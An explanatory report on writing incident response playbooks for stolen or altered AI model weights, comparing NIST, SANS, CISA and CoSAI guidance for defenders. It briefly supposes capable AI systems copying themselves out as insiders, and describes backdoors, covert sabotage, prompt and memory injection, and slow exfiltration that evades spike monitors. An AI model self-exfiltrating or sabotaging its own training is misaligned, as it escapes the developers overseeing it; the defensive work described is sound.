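# Incident Response Playbooks for the Compromise of AI Model Weights

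## What is an incident response playbook, and why is the theft of model weights a hard case for one?

An incident response playbook is a set of written steps, with named roles, that people follow during a particular kind of security incident. Organisations commonly write them for ransomware or stolen administrator accounts. An AI developer has reason to write one for its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a usable copy of them can run the model. The two best-known general incident response schemes come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Both have stages that run roughly from preparation through detection and containment to recovery. These stages suit most computer systems but fit weights less easily, because of what a copy lets its holder do.

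### Events, incidents and the documents around them

NIST's current guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login or a software update. An adverse event is one with a bad consequence, whatever the cause, including a power failure. The definition of an incident is narrower and comes from a 2014 federal statute. An incident either puts the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system in actual or imminent jeopardy, without lawful authority, or breaks (or is about to break) the law or the organisation's security rules.

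When a researcher's job reads a file of model weights, that is an event, and a large developer will log a great many like it. If a power failure corrupts the file, that is an adverse event, though not one for the security team. If an account that normally runs small tests reads the whole file at night from an unfamiliar machine, somebody has to find out whether the account's owner did it. If the owner did not, the developer has an incident. Because the definition includes the word "imminent", the developer also has an incident when an intruder holds working credentials for the storage system but has not yet read any data.

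NIST's 2012 guide, which Revision 3 replaced, defined an incident as a violation, or imminent threat of violation, of security policies or standard security practices. A developer with no written rule about who may copy weights could have spent the first hours after a theft arguing over whether anyone had violated a policy or standard practice. Under the current definition, danger to the confidentiality of the weights is enough to make an event an incident.

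An organisation's incident response policy, plan, procedures and playbooks go from general to specific. The policy states management's commitment, defines terms and assigns authority. Nelson and colleagues give the example of stating which roles may confiscate, disconnect or shut down equipment. The plan is the "roadmap" for the organisation's whole ability to respond. In 2012, NIST listed the plan's contents, including goals, senior management's approval, measures of effectiveness and how the response team communicates with everyone else, and recommended reviewing the plan at least once a year. Procedures are based on the policy and the plan, and are detailed enough to include checklists and forms. A playbook is one format for procedures, built around a scenario, which Nelson and colleagues suggest can make them easier to use.

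For model weights, a developer's policy might give its head of security the authority to disconnect the training cluster from the internet. The plan would set out how the security team reaches the head of training at three in the morning. The playbook would list the commands for cutting the connection, in order, and name the role that runs them. Without the policy, a responder would have the right commands but no permission to run them.

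Nelson and colleagues cite *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) as a model of the format. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it for civilian federal agencies to use when malicious activity is confirmed and the agency has declared a major incident or cannot yet rule one out. Its examples include data exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data out of an organisation, so the theft of weights would fit. CISA excludes incidents that seem to result only from unintentional behaviour, but it would be a mistake for an AI developer to copy that exclusion. If an engineer accidentally puts a model in a public storage folder and even one stranger downloads it, the developer has lost control of the weights just as it would in a theft.

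### Weights, checkpoints and where the copies are

The US research organisation RAND (2024) uses "weights" to mean all the parameters that a model learns in training. They are numbers arranged in very large matrices. Training adjusts them over weeks or months in a training environment, which consists of accelerators (specialised AI chips), storage, networks, the scheduler that assigns jobs to machines, and the accounts that staff and software use to access all of these.

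Hardware fails during runs of that length, so the training software saves a checkpoint at intervals. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights, often with other data needed to resume the run, and that data can be larger than the weights themselves. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every parameter. At four bytes each, those averages add 8 terabytes (TB) to the checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model whose weights take 2 TB. A thief who only wants to run the model doesn't need the extra 8 TB.

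Each checkpoint is also a working model, with the abilities it had gained by the time it was saved. Early checkpoints are worth less, but a late one may have nearly all of the finished model's ability and none of its safety training, the stage in which developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. A playbook that covers only the finished, released model would leave out such checkpoints.

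Copies of the weights usually sit in four kinds of place:

- **Checkpoint storage**, where a long run can leave many saved versions of the same model.
- **Inference servers**, the machines that run the model for users. Every working instance needs the full set of weights in memory, usually spread over several accelerators, so a popular model exists in many live copies.
- **Researchers' own machines.** Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, reported that developers still sometimes kept weights on researchers' hardware and laptops, and expected the practice to shrink.
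- **Cloud providers**, where a developer rents its computers and another company's staff administer the machines underneath.

RAND advised developers to move all copies of the weights onto a small number of monitored systems, and listed additional, less secure copies of sensitive data among the routes an attacker might take. It also observed that most people who work with weights don't need to read the full file and could instead use an interface that makes copying hard. Both points matter for response as well as prevention. If a developer doesn't know how many copies exist, it can't check them all, and a finding of no sign of theft applies only to the places it checked.

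### Four things a playbook has to keep apart

People use "model theft" for several different events. They call for different responses, and in only one of them does anyone take the weights.

The first is copying, in which someone duplicates the weights without permission. If the copy leaves the developer's control, the event is weight theft. The person responsible may be an outsider or an employee. Thiergart argues that developers should also treat capable AI systems as a new kind of insider that might try to copy themselves out.

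An attacker can also alter the weights in place, for instance to make the model misbehave when it encounters a particular phrase. Thiergart describes covert sabotage that gradually makes a model underperform, so that the developer unknowingly spends money and time on a damaged system. In the standards' terms, copying harms confidentiality and alteration harms integrity. A developer can often undo an alteration by restoring a checkpoint that predates it, if it can establish which checkpoints do, but it has no equivalent way to undo the theft of a copy.

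In unauthorised use, somebody runs the model without permission while the weights stay on the authorised servers. A case from April 2026 shows how this differs from theft. Fortune (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, described how a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release. One of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and they guessed the model's location from leaked knowledge of Anthropic's past practice. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, they got in through the contractor's environment, and Anthropic had found no evidence of impact on its core systems. The breach was potentially dangerous, given what the model could do, but neither account describes anyone taking a file,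 and access of this kind ends when the developer closes the route.

The last is imitation, usually through distillation, which Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) defines as training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Competitors can also distill a model by asking it enormous numbers of questions and training on the answers. Anthropic attributed over 16 million such exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) describes similar campaigns by six Chinese companies against several American developers.

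Distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the answers of another, needs a different response from the theft of weights because a distiller relies on the developer's servers to keep answering. RAND includes "mimicry" of weights in its subject and lists distillation among the ways to attack them, which is sensible when asking how a rival might end up with something like your model, but less helpful to a responder. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within a day. It had to, because it held only answers from the old one. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, subtly altering the responses that suspected distillers receive, and sharing intelligence between companies. These measures rely on the distiller's need for continued access, so they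 would do nothing about weights that have already been stolen.

The following sections cover the copying and alteration of weights. Unauthorised use and distillation deserve their own playbooks, so they are discussed only where they involve the weights. This overlap can arise early in an investigation, because an intruder on an inference server may be there to use the model or to copy it, and the first alert will seldom show which.

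### Why weights are a hard case

Unlike stolen model weights, a stolen password can be made useless to the thief. A password is valuable because a server will accept it, and once the owner changes it, the server stops accepting the old one. The thief may have done harm by then, but can't keep using the password. Most of the credentials that responders deal with work this way, including access tokens and the certificates that identify machines.

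Nothing similar works for stolen weights, because a copy runs without the owner's involvement. According to RAND, someone who has the weights needs only two more things to use the model without restriction or monitoring. One is the model's architecture, the structure that the numbers fit into, which a thief might infer from the weights themselves. The other is computing power to run it, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. These are 2024 figures for models that are now old, but they show how much of the expense is in training, which a thief doesn't have to pay for. The developer's filters and account bans don't protect a stolen copy because they operate on the developer's servers, and whoever holds the copy can train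 away the refusals built into the model, as Thiergart notes.

The owner also cannot recall the stolen copy. A court can order a known thief to delete it, but nobody can verify that no duplicates remain, and a foreign intelligence service will not comply. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Such a leak complicates the later stages of a response, where the standards assume that a team can contain the damage and restore what it lost.

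Stealing model weights leaves the original file unchanged, and the training run and inference servers keep working as before. By contrast, something stops working in three of the seven example incidents that Nelson and colleagues give: a flooded web service, industrial equipment that an intruder shuts down, and computers locked by ransomware. Such incidents are easy to notice. If the developer learns of a weight theft at all, it learns from logs and network records, or from an outsider who has seen the model somewhere it should not be.

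The size of model weights does favour the defender. RAND argues that because frontier models run to terabytes, unauthorised copying is easier to monitor or prevent. The research secrets behind a model, by contrast, can be a couple of lines of code, according to Thiergart. But a model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 TB, or 16 trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 billion bits per second (10 Gbit/s) can transfer that in 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. Developers often compress models to make them cheaper to run, and at half a byte per parameter the file shrinks to 0.5 TB.

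| Speed of the connection | 2 TB (two bytes per parameter) | 0.5 TB (half a byte per parameter) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbit/s | about 44 hours | about 11 hours |
| 1 Gbit/s | about 4 hours 27 minutes | about 67 minutes |
| 10 Gbit/s | about 27 minutes | about 7 minutes |
| 100 Gbit/s | under 3 minutes | 40 seconds |

These are best cases for the thief, assuming the whole connection is free and there is no overhead. Even so, 27 minutes is not long for a person to receive an alert, work out what it means and find someone with the authority to act on it. A patient thief could instead spread the transfer over 30 days. Moving 2 TB would then need only about 6 megabits per second, roughly the rate of a high-definition video stream, and a monitor that looks for sudden spikes would not detect it. A thief could also carry the weights out on a portable drive, which can hold 2 TB.

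The time a transfer takes still matters, because a model with a large share of its weights missing will generally not produce anything useful. A responder who stops a transfer halfway may therefore have prevented the loss. Encryption can also leave the thief with a file but no usable model, as long as the key in use at the time of the theft stays secret. Changing the key afterwards, as one would change a stolen password, protects the developer's own copies but not the stolen one, which the old key will still open.

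Other kinds of information share these properties. Nobody can recall leaked medical records or stolen source code, and responders have long experience with both. A stolen model also loses some of its value as better ones come out, unlike medical records. But medical records describe people, and source code usually needs other systems and people who understand it before it is worth much, whereas whoever holds stolen weights can run them the same day, and the developer may never identify that holder.

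## What do NIST SP 800-61 Revision 3 and the SANS cycle tell an organisation to do?

NIST and the SANS Institute wrote their schemes for organisations in general, and neither deals with model weights. Revision 3 mentions AI once, in a list of other risks that should inform decisions about incidents. AI companies don't have to follow either scheme, because Revision 3 is voluntary outside government and the SANS cycle is teaching material. But an AI developer's playbook will probably borrow from both, because the developer's security staff are likely to know them already. The Portland State University course page *Incident Response* describes them as the two frameworks that dominate practice.

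### The 2012 cycle and why NIST replaced it

Revision 2, published in August 2012 as NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, divides the work into four phases:

1. **Preparation.** The organisation sets up and trains a response team, gets the tools it needs, and secures its systems so that fewer incidents happen.
2. **Detection and analysis.** The team works out which warning signs are real, and how far the problem extends.
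3. **Containment, eradication and recovery.** The team limits the damage, removes things like malware and breached accounts, and returns systems to normal.
4. **Post-incident activity.** Everyone involved meets within several days to go over what happened, and the team writes a report on the cause and the cost.

NIST drew these phases as a circle, with the lessons of one incident used to prepare for the next. The circle also contained a smaller loop, in which a team removing malware from one machine, for example, would often go back to detection to check whether other machines had it too.

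According to NIST SP 800-61 Revision 3, the circle suited the conditions of 2012, when incidents were relatively rare, most were narrow, and the response was usually over within a day or two. A separate team could deal with one, hold its meeting and wait for the next. By 2025 incidents were frequent and did far more damage, and recovery often took weeks or months. Revision 3 gives no figures for either change, but it reasonably concludes that lessons held until the end of recovery can arrive too late to be useful. Suppose an AI developer learns in the first week of an investigation that an intruder came in through a contractor's account. If it waits three months for the final meeting before checking its other contractors, its other training clusters stay exposed all that time.

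NIST released a draft of the replacement on 3 April 2024 and the final version exactly a year later.

### How Revision 3 works

Revision 3 drops the circular model and arranges its advice under the six headings, or Functions, of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (CSF), a general catalogue of security outcomes. Govern, Identify and Protect cover ongoing work: setting policy and assigning authority, knowing what the organisation owns and what threatens it, and putting safeguards in place. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself, from finding a possible attack to restoring what it damaged.

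NIST SP 800-61 Revision 3 puts Improvement, formally part of Identify, between these two groups. Lessons from any Function can go into it at any time and lead to changes in all six. In the contractor example, the developer would check the other accounts in the first week, while the investigation was still running.

Each Function splits into Categories, and each Category into Subcategories. A Subcategory is a single outcome, such as keeping an inventory of data. Every Function, Category and Subcategory has its own row in one of two tables, covering preparation and lessons learned in one and the response to an incident in the other. Many rows also carry advice, marked with a letter:

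- R is a recommendation, something the organisation should do.
- C is a consideration, something it should think about doing.
- N is a note with extra information.

In the code GV.OC-03.R1, GV stands for Govern, OC for its Category on organisational context, 03 for the third outcome in that Category and R1 for the first recommendation. The recommendation is that the organisation count its duties to notify people and report breaches among its security requirements. If a developer writes such codes beside the steps in its playbook, a new responder can look up the source of each step.

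The letter beside each item in Revision 3 shows whether NIST recommends it or only suggests considering it. Naming a lead for each incident, for example, is only a C (consideration), but a developer would be unwise to start investigating a theft of weights without a lead.

Every row also has a priority. High means that the item is a core incident response activity for most organisations, Medium that it directly supports the response, and Low that it supports it indirectly. All 43 rows in the response table are High, so the ratings can't help a responder choose between tasks once an incident has begun. They are more useful beforehand, when an organisation is deciding what to build, because the 91 rows in the preparation table are divided into 8 High, 57 Medium and 26 Low.

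### The six SANS steps

The SANS cycle has six steps: preparation, identification, containment, eradication, recovery and lessons learned. *Incident Handler's Handbook* (Kral, 2012) explains the basics of each step and includes a checklist, so that managers can create their own policies and response teams. A 2017 SANS white paper, *A Practical Example of Incident Response to a Network Based Attack*, describes the six steps as commonly accepted.

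The SANS text most relevant to model weights is probably the undated *APT Incident Handling Checklist*, which uses "advanced persistent threat" (APT) to mean well-funded teams whose job is to steal intellectual property. According to the checklist, such theft makes economic sense when stealing the data costs less than developing it from scratch. Weights fit that description well because they are expensive to train. The checklist also allows for an attacker who tampers with data so that its owner acts on false information, which is close to the covert sabotage of a model.

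In outline, the checklist gives these instructions:

1. **Preparation.** Record who owns every system and its data. Set up encrypted email and chat, if possible away from the usual servers, and keep a telephone list offline. Make sure responders have authority on every system. Decide in advance when to watch an intruder in order to learn more and when to disconnect them, and how a responder may depart from that plan.
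2. **Identification.** Look for signs such as remote-control software and hidden communication channels. Some signs come from outside, including a call from the police, a blackmail demand or the organisation's data turning up on a public website. Tell only the people who need to know.
3. **Containment.** Carry out the chosen strategy. Use what is known about the intruder's tools and addresses to find other affected machines. Work out what the intruder stole, and decide whether to contact the police, partners and customers.
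4. **Eradication.** Copy the memory and disks of every affected machine as evidence. Then remove the intruder's tools and close both the routes by which data left and the routes back in.
5. **Recovery.** Rebuild systems so that the same attack would fail. Move critical data to more restricted areas and start auditing access to it.
6. **Lessons learned.** Avoid blame. Reconsider what the organisation's data is worth to this kind of attacker, and improve its defences, for instance with honey tokens (fake files planted to reveal anyone who touches them).

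Most of this applies to an AI developer, but restricting critical data and auditing access to it come fifth on the list, after the theft. Doing both at that point will protect the next model, but a developer needs them in place before anyone tries to steal the current one.

Working out what the intruder stole is also harder at the scale of a training environment. The checklist calls full packet capture, which keeps a copy of everything that crosses the network, "invaluable" for this. A single 100 Gbit/s connection running at full speed would produce about 1,080 terabytes (TB) a day, and a training environment has many such connections. A developer could more plausibly record only the traffic that leaves the environment, but the checklist warns that the recorded traffic may be encrypted.

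At least one SANS course has moved on from the six steps. Jon Gorenflo of the SANS Institute (2026) explains that SEC504, its incident-handling course, now teaches the Dynamic Approach to Incident Response (DAIR). After detecting and verifying an incident, the team repeats a loop of scoping, containing, eradicating and recovering until the team and the organisation's decision-makers agree that they have dealt with the incident.

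Gorenflo argues that real incidents don't unfold in a straight line, and that their scope almost always grows. In his example, a team starts with one affected workstation. While containing it, the team discovers how the intruder kept a foothold there and searches every other computer for the same trace. The search turns up an internet address that the attacker uses, so the team has to contain and eradicate again. An investigation into stolen weights would probably widen in the same way, from one account that read one checkpoint to every other checkpoint the account could access.

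NIST's 2012 guide already had teams return to detection in the middle of a response. NIST has since tied incident response to everyday security work, while SANS's DAIR changes the order of work within a single response. A developer can use both changes. Revision 3 tells organisations to use whichever life cycle suits them best, so they can follow it and keep the SANS vocabulary.

### How the three schemes line up

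Revision 3 has a table matching the 2012 phases to the CSF Functions. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) matches the Functions to the closest SANS steps. It was published by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS. The alignment below combines the two mappings, and "Improvement" in it is the part of Identify that collects lessons.

| Revision 2 (2012) | Revision 3 (2025) | SANS cycle |
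|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect | Preparation |
| Detection and analysis | Detect, Improvement | Identification |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond, Improvement | Containment, eradication |
| Containment, eradication and recovery (continued) | Recover, Improvement | Recovery |
| Post-incident activity | Improvement | Lessons learned |

The old phases are still in use. CoSAI adopts Revision 3 as its main reference but arranges its response workflow under the 2012 headings.

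The table is a fair guide, but it doesn't show two problems that could confuse a team dealing with weights. The first is that the CSF and the SANS cycle use similar terms for different things. In the CSF, Identify means knowing your assets and risks, which happens before an incident, whereas identification in the SANS cycle means noticing that an incident is under way. If a responder says the team is "still on identify", some people on the call may misunderstand. A playbook should use one set of terms throughout.

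The other problem is that the schemes differ on when to establish whether the weights were taken, the most important question after a suspected theft. The 2012 guide has the team establish an incident's scope during detection and analysis. Revision 3 puts most of the investigation under Respond, and the SANS checklist has responders work out what the intruder stole during containment. These differences hardly matter when one small team does everything. In a larger organisation, where one group handles detection and another handles containment, each could assume that the other is checking whether the weights were taken. The playbook should therefore assign that check to a named role, whichever stage it falls in.

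### What Revision 3 leaves out

Revision 3 tells an organisation what to achieve, but mostly not how. Nelson and colleagues think it is "no longer feasible" to keep the details of incident response in one static document, because those details change so often and differ so much between technologies and organisations. NIST put links to outside resources on a project page, which it can update without reissuing the guidance, and NIST (2025) encouraged readers to use the page and the guidance together.

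Much of what Revision 3 removed was practical. The 2012 guide had scales for rating an incident, criteria for choosing a containment strategy and a list of questions for the final meeting. It also suggested how long to wait for a colleague to answer before trying someone more senior (perhaps 15 minutes). Revision 3 keeps some of the underlying ideas without the detail. For instance, it lists recoverability as a factor to weigh in an incident but gives no scale for rating it.

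A developer can still borrow from the 2012 guide, but the guide's rating scales show why the developer should adapt what it borrows. If someone copies a model's weights and publishes them, the theft rates "None" for functional impact, because the developer can still provide all its services. It rates "Proprietary Breach" for information impact and "Not Recoverable" for recoverability. NIST's example of a "Not Recoverable" incident is one in which someone has taken sensitive data and posted it publicly.

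These ratings are accurate, but they can lead to a bad decision about urgency. NIST's ideal candidate for immediate action was an incident with a high functional impact that takes little effort to recover from. Weight theft has a low functional impact and can't be recovered from. NIST reasoned that a team should not spend time on an impossible recovery, and could pass part of the work to a more strategic group. That makes sense once the weights have been copied out. But if the transfer is still running, a team that prioritises by functional impact could fix a broken website first, when stopping the transfer in the next ten minutes might save the model.

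Revision 3 cites as examples two 2021 playbooks, which CISA wrote after a presidential order required the government to develop a standard set of procedures. One covers incidents, and the other covers vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. The incident playbook follows the 2012 phases that Revision 3 replaced, so a reader of Revision 3 has to map its guidance back to those phases.

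CISA's playbook is still much closer to something a responder could use. It includes a checklist with space to record each action taken and the date it was completed. It also lists questions for investigators, such as how the intruder first got in, which accounts they control, and whether and how data has left. A table pairs common attack techniques with the logs likely to show them. Because intruders may be watching the response, CISA advises telephoning the users of compromised machines instead of emailing them, and not sending malware samples to public analysis services, where the attacker might notice them.

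An AI developer could not use this playbook as it stands. Some of the changes are simple, such as replacing the instructions to report to CISA and the White House budget office. Others need knowledge of how the developer trains its models:

- For data theft, CISA lists firewall, web, network and cloud logs. A developer would add records of who read each checkpoint and which jobs the scheduler ran, as well as any use of portable drives, which network logs would miss.
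- CISA defines the aim of containment as removing the intruder's access, which does nothing about a copy that has already left.
- CISA wrote one playbook for every kind of major incident, so a developer would have to add the names of the storage systems that hold its weights.

In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan encouraged CISA to update its playbooks to cover AI, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. According to CyberScoop, the plan also calls for CISA to revise its guidance so that agencies involve their chief AI officers. But CISA writes these playbooks for civilian federal agencies, so even a good update is unlikely to cover how a private developer should protect a training run.

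The developer therefore has to write its own playbook. Revision 3 accepts that nobody can write detailed procedures for every situation, and suggests documenting the most common types of incident. A developer that chose its playbooks this way might never get to weight theft, which is rare, as far as anyone knows, compared with phishing and stolen passwords. Revision 3 also recommends maintaining procedures for particularly important processes that an emergency may suddenly require, such as redeploying the system that checks everyone's logins. This is a better justification for a weight theft playbook, since cutting a training cluster off from the internet is surely one of those processes.

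### Do the default priorities suit model weights?

The priorities in Revision 3 look odd when applied to model weights. Under Protect, Revision 3 rates only backups High. It rates keeping stored data confidential Medium, along with several other things a developer would need after a suspected theft.

| Outcome in Revision 3 | Priority | Use for model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Backups (PR.DS-11) | High | Restores altered weights, but can't undo a theft |
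| Protection of stored data (PR.DS-01) | Medium | Covers checkpoints in storage |
| Protection of data in transit (PR.DS-02) | Medium | Covers weights moving between storage and servers |
| Protection of data in use (PR.DS-10) | Medium | Covers weights in the memory of accelerators |
| Inventory of data (ID.AM-07) | Medium | Shows where the copies are |
| Log records (PR.PS-04) | Medium | May hold the only evidence of a theft |

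NIST SP 800-61 Revision 3 notes that backups are particularly important when an incident affects the integrity or availability of data. In a ransomware attack, for example, the attacker locks the files, and the organisation can restore them from a clean backup. Backups of model weights also increase the risk of theft, because each one is another complete copy to guard.

NIST's ratings measure how central an activity is to incident response, so they do not show that NIST considers backups more important than secrecy. Nelson and colleagues explain that most items in the preparation table rank lower because they are not specific to carrying out a response, and that a lower rank does not mean an organisation can do without them. Responders restore backups during an incident, whereas other staff should have encrypted the checkpoints months earlier. A developer that used the ratings to choose its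 security measures would be misusing them.

Even on those terms, two of the Medium ratings look too low for weights. A team investigating a suspected theft has to search the inventory for every copy and check the logs to see who read each one. That work is most of the response to this kind of incident, so it is closer to NIST's definition of High, a core incident response activity, than to its definition of Medium.

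Confidentiality is harder to judge. Encryption should probably stay at Medium under NIST's definitions, since it protects data before incident response begins. But those definitions describe "most organizations", which can usually repair much of the damage when a safeguard fails. A developer can't do that once it has lost its weights, which is a fair reason for an exception.

Revision 3 allows for such changes. It calls its priorities a starting point and encourages organisations to customise them. It also suggests that others could write versions for narrower audiences, such as small businesses or educational institutions. NIST calls this kind of document a Community Profile. People typically develop one for a particular sector, technology or type of threat, so model weights would qualify. If several AI developers wrote such a profile together, a cloud provider that hosts more than one of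 them could use a single list of priorities to prepare for a theft.

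## What AI-specific guidance and rules already cover weight theft?

A developer writing a playbook for weight theft can draw on existing guidance for AI incidents. Some of it mentions model theft, but the best-known documents don't give responders steps for handling it. They are mostly meant for companies that run chatbots and AI agents, where the likely attack is a malicious prompt. California law and a European code of practice mention weights by name, but mainly to set when a developer must report an incident.

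The most detailed guidance is CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework*. According to OASIS's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025), CoSAI released it in November 2025 together with a framework for signing models. A digital signature lets a developer check that nobody has altered the weights, but it does not help against theft, because a stolen copy still has a valid signature.

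### What CoSAI means by model theft

CoSAI includes "Model Theft/Extraction" in both of its lists of AI incident types. The list in its summary has 11 types in four groups, and the one in a later chapter has 20 types in five domains: data, models, deployment, infrastructure and user interaction. The longer list defines the term as the unauthorised duplication or stealing of a model's weights and architecture, which includes weight theft.

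In the example beside that definition, someone reverse engineers a company's chatbot to replicate its behaviour. This is imitation rather than weight theft, and it calls for a different response because the imitator never holds the weights.

The types also overlap. If an intruder gains administrator rights on a storage system and copies a checkpoint, the incident counts as unauthorised access, data leakage and model theft in CoSAI's longer list. Responders are supposed to classify the incident during initial triage, but the list gives no type precedence over another. A developer could add a rule to its own playbook that the team treats any incident in which weights may have left its systems as weight theft, whatever else it may be.

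CoSAI covers alteration more clearly. It lists "backdoor attacks", in which someone implants hidden behaviour that a particular condition activates. This category does not cover the gradual sabotage of a model's performance.

### Phases written for deployed models

CoSAI's summary has five phases, which are the four from NIST's 2012 guide with containment split off from eradication and recovery. Some of the preparation advice suits weights well, such as encrypting checkpoints, keeping an inventory of model files and deciding who may put new weights into production. But the summary also describes the inventory as a list of *production* models, and a developer that took this literally would leave out every checkpoint of a model still in training.

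The rest of the plan mostly covers AI systems already serving users. Its stated scope is large language models, agents, and systems that look up documents before answering (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). CoSAI analyses five ways of building such systems, and none includes a training cluster.

CoSAI lists 12 attributes that a company should log, including the text of each prompt, the model's reply, the number of tokens and the tools that an agent used. These records would help a team investigate a manipulated chatbot. But someone who copies a checkpoint from storage sends no prompt and gets no reply, so most of the 12 fields would be empty. The time and the identity of the account would still be useful, and elsewhere in the plan CoSAI recommends recording logins and patterns of data access. The details that matter most in a theft are which file the account read, how much of it, and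 where the data went, and a developer would have to add those to the log.

The containment measures have the same bias. For a basic language model, CoSAI suggests checking inputs, filtering content and lowering the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the model's answers are. None of these would slow a file transfer, but the general measures on the same list, such as isolating a component or blocking a user or network address, could stop one.

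CoSAI tells responders to make forensic copies before containment, and lists copies of the model weights among the evidence to preserve. This could do harm in a theft. The original file hasn't changed, so a copy of it proves very little and gives the developer one more copy to guard. Copying also takes time, and the thief could finish transferring the weights first. The advice makes sense when somebody has tampered with a model, because the altered file is the evidence.

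### CACAO and the sample playbooks

CoSAI provides its sample playbooks in CACAO (Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations), an OASIS standard for writing playbooks that software can read. A CACAO playbook is a structured file of steps, each linked to the next. Software can carry out some steps, such as running a script, and pass others to a person as instructions.

A workflow can have eight types of step. It begins with a *start* step and finishes with an *end* step. An *action* step runs commands or gives a person instructions, and a *playbook-action* step runs another playbook. At an *if* step, the workflow follows one of two routes depending on whether a condition is true. At a *switch* step, it follows one of several. A *while* step repeats for as long as its condition holds, and a *parallel* step runs several steps at once.

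The samples don't include a playbook for weight theft, but the format could express one. It might begin like this:

1. An action step checks how much of each checkpoint a suspicious account has read.
2. An if step compares the answer with a limit that the developer set in advance.
3. If the account is over the limit, a parallel step suspends it, blocks outgoing connections from the machines it used and saves the logs.
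4. A while step keeps checking whether data is still leaving, and blocks any new route it finds.

Software could complete the first three steps in seconds, which helps when a transfer takes minutes. But the format can also cause delays because, as CoSAI describes it, a parallel step doesn't finish until everything inside it has finished. If a developer put a phone call to an executive in the third step, the check for continuing transfers would wait until the executive answered.

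CACAO also supports digital signatures and version control. Before relying on a playbook, responders could use both to check that an intruder who has been inside the network for weeks has not edited it.

The six samples cover the following attacks:

- **Data poisoning**, in which someone plants misleading examples in the data used for training.
- **Prompt injection**, in which malicious instructions reach a model through a user's message, a web page or an agent's settings.
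- **Memory injection**, in which an attacker's ordinary-looking questions lead an agent to store false reasoning that it later applies to other people's requests.
- **Retrieval poisoning**, in which false labels on documents or products change what a RAG system finds.
- **Cloud credential abuse**, in which an attacker obtains a server's credentials and uses them to take data.
- **Agent poisoning**, in which an attacker plants bad examples in an agent's memory and retrieves them with a hidden trigger.

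CoSAI's playbooks don't cover weight theft, although its summary gives "Model/Data Exfiltration or Leakage" as an example of a playbook. The summary does provide a six-part outline that a developer could fill in: the type of incident, how to detect it, how to judge its severity, containment steps, eradication and recovery, and a communication plan with pre-approved messages.

The samples also need more work than their publisher suggests. In a post introducing the framework, CoSAI (2025) called them "immediately usable" and said that each includes detection, triage, containment and recovery. The data poisoning playbook has only two working steps, in which a program scans the training data for anomalies and a person reviews the scores. It has no instructions for what to do if the data is poisoned. The other five use a "decision" step, which isn't one of CACAO's eight step types, so a developer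 would probably have to rewrite them before software built for the standard could run them.

### How far the credential playbook reaches

The sample on cloud credentials is the closest to weight theft. Cloud servers often get temporary credentials from an internal address called the metadata service. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker tricks a server into making a request for them. If that request goes to the metadata service, the attacker can get the server's credentials.

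CoSAI illustrates the attack with the 2019 breach of Capital One, an American bank. A former Amazon Web Services employee exploited a misconfigured firewall, gained access to more than 700 storage areas and downloaded about 30 gigabytes of data on over 106 million people. The bank logged the activity, but no alert drew attention to it, and the bank learned of the breach from an outsider.

The playbook's steps are:

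1. Look for signs of SSRF or misuse of the metadata service, followed by an unusual search through storage.
2. If there are no such signs, stop.
3. Isolate the affected server and disable its credentials.
4. Alert the security operations centre.
5. Remove permissions that the server didn't need.
6. Check the storage logs to find out how much data left, when, and to which addresses.
7. Notify regulators and affected customers.
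8. Record the cause and the gaps in detection.

Most of this would work if a thief used a server's stolen credentials to reach checkpoints in a developer's cloud storage. Containment comes before the alert, so nobody has to wait for approval while the data is leaving. Disabling the credentials matters more than isolating the server, since a thief can use them from another machine, as the Capital One attacker did to download the data to a personal computer. The sixth step could also do much to establish whether the thief has a working copy of the model, which is the most important question. If the logs show that 0.5 TB left and the smallest version of the model is 2 TB, the thief probably didn't get a working copy by that route.

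A 2 TB model is about 67 times as large as all the data taken from Capital One, so stealing it would be more likely to set off an alarm based on data volume.

But the playbook covers only attacks that use SSRF. If an employee copies the weights using a valid account, responders will find no SSRF, and the second step will end the response before anyone has disabled anything. The playbook also has no steps for a thief who reads weights from the memory of an inference server or carries them out on a portable drive, and it doesn't tell responders to look at other checkpoints that the same credentials could open. A developer could fix some of this by replacing the second step with a broader question, such as whether any account has read weights without a known reason.

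### Guidance from the US government and Microsoft

US government documents from late 2026 use "super intelligence", or SI, for what earlier ones called artificial intelligence. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal departments and agencies to switch terms. The new term doesn't limit the guidance to systems more capable than people.

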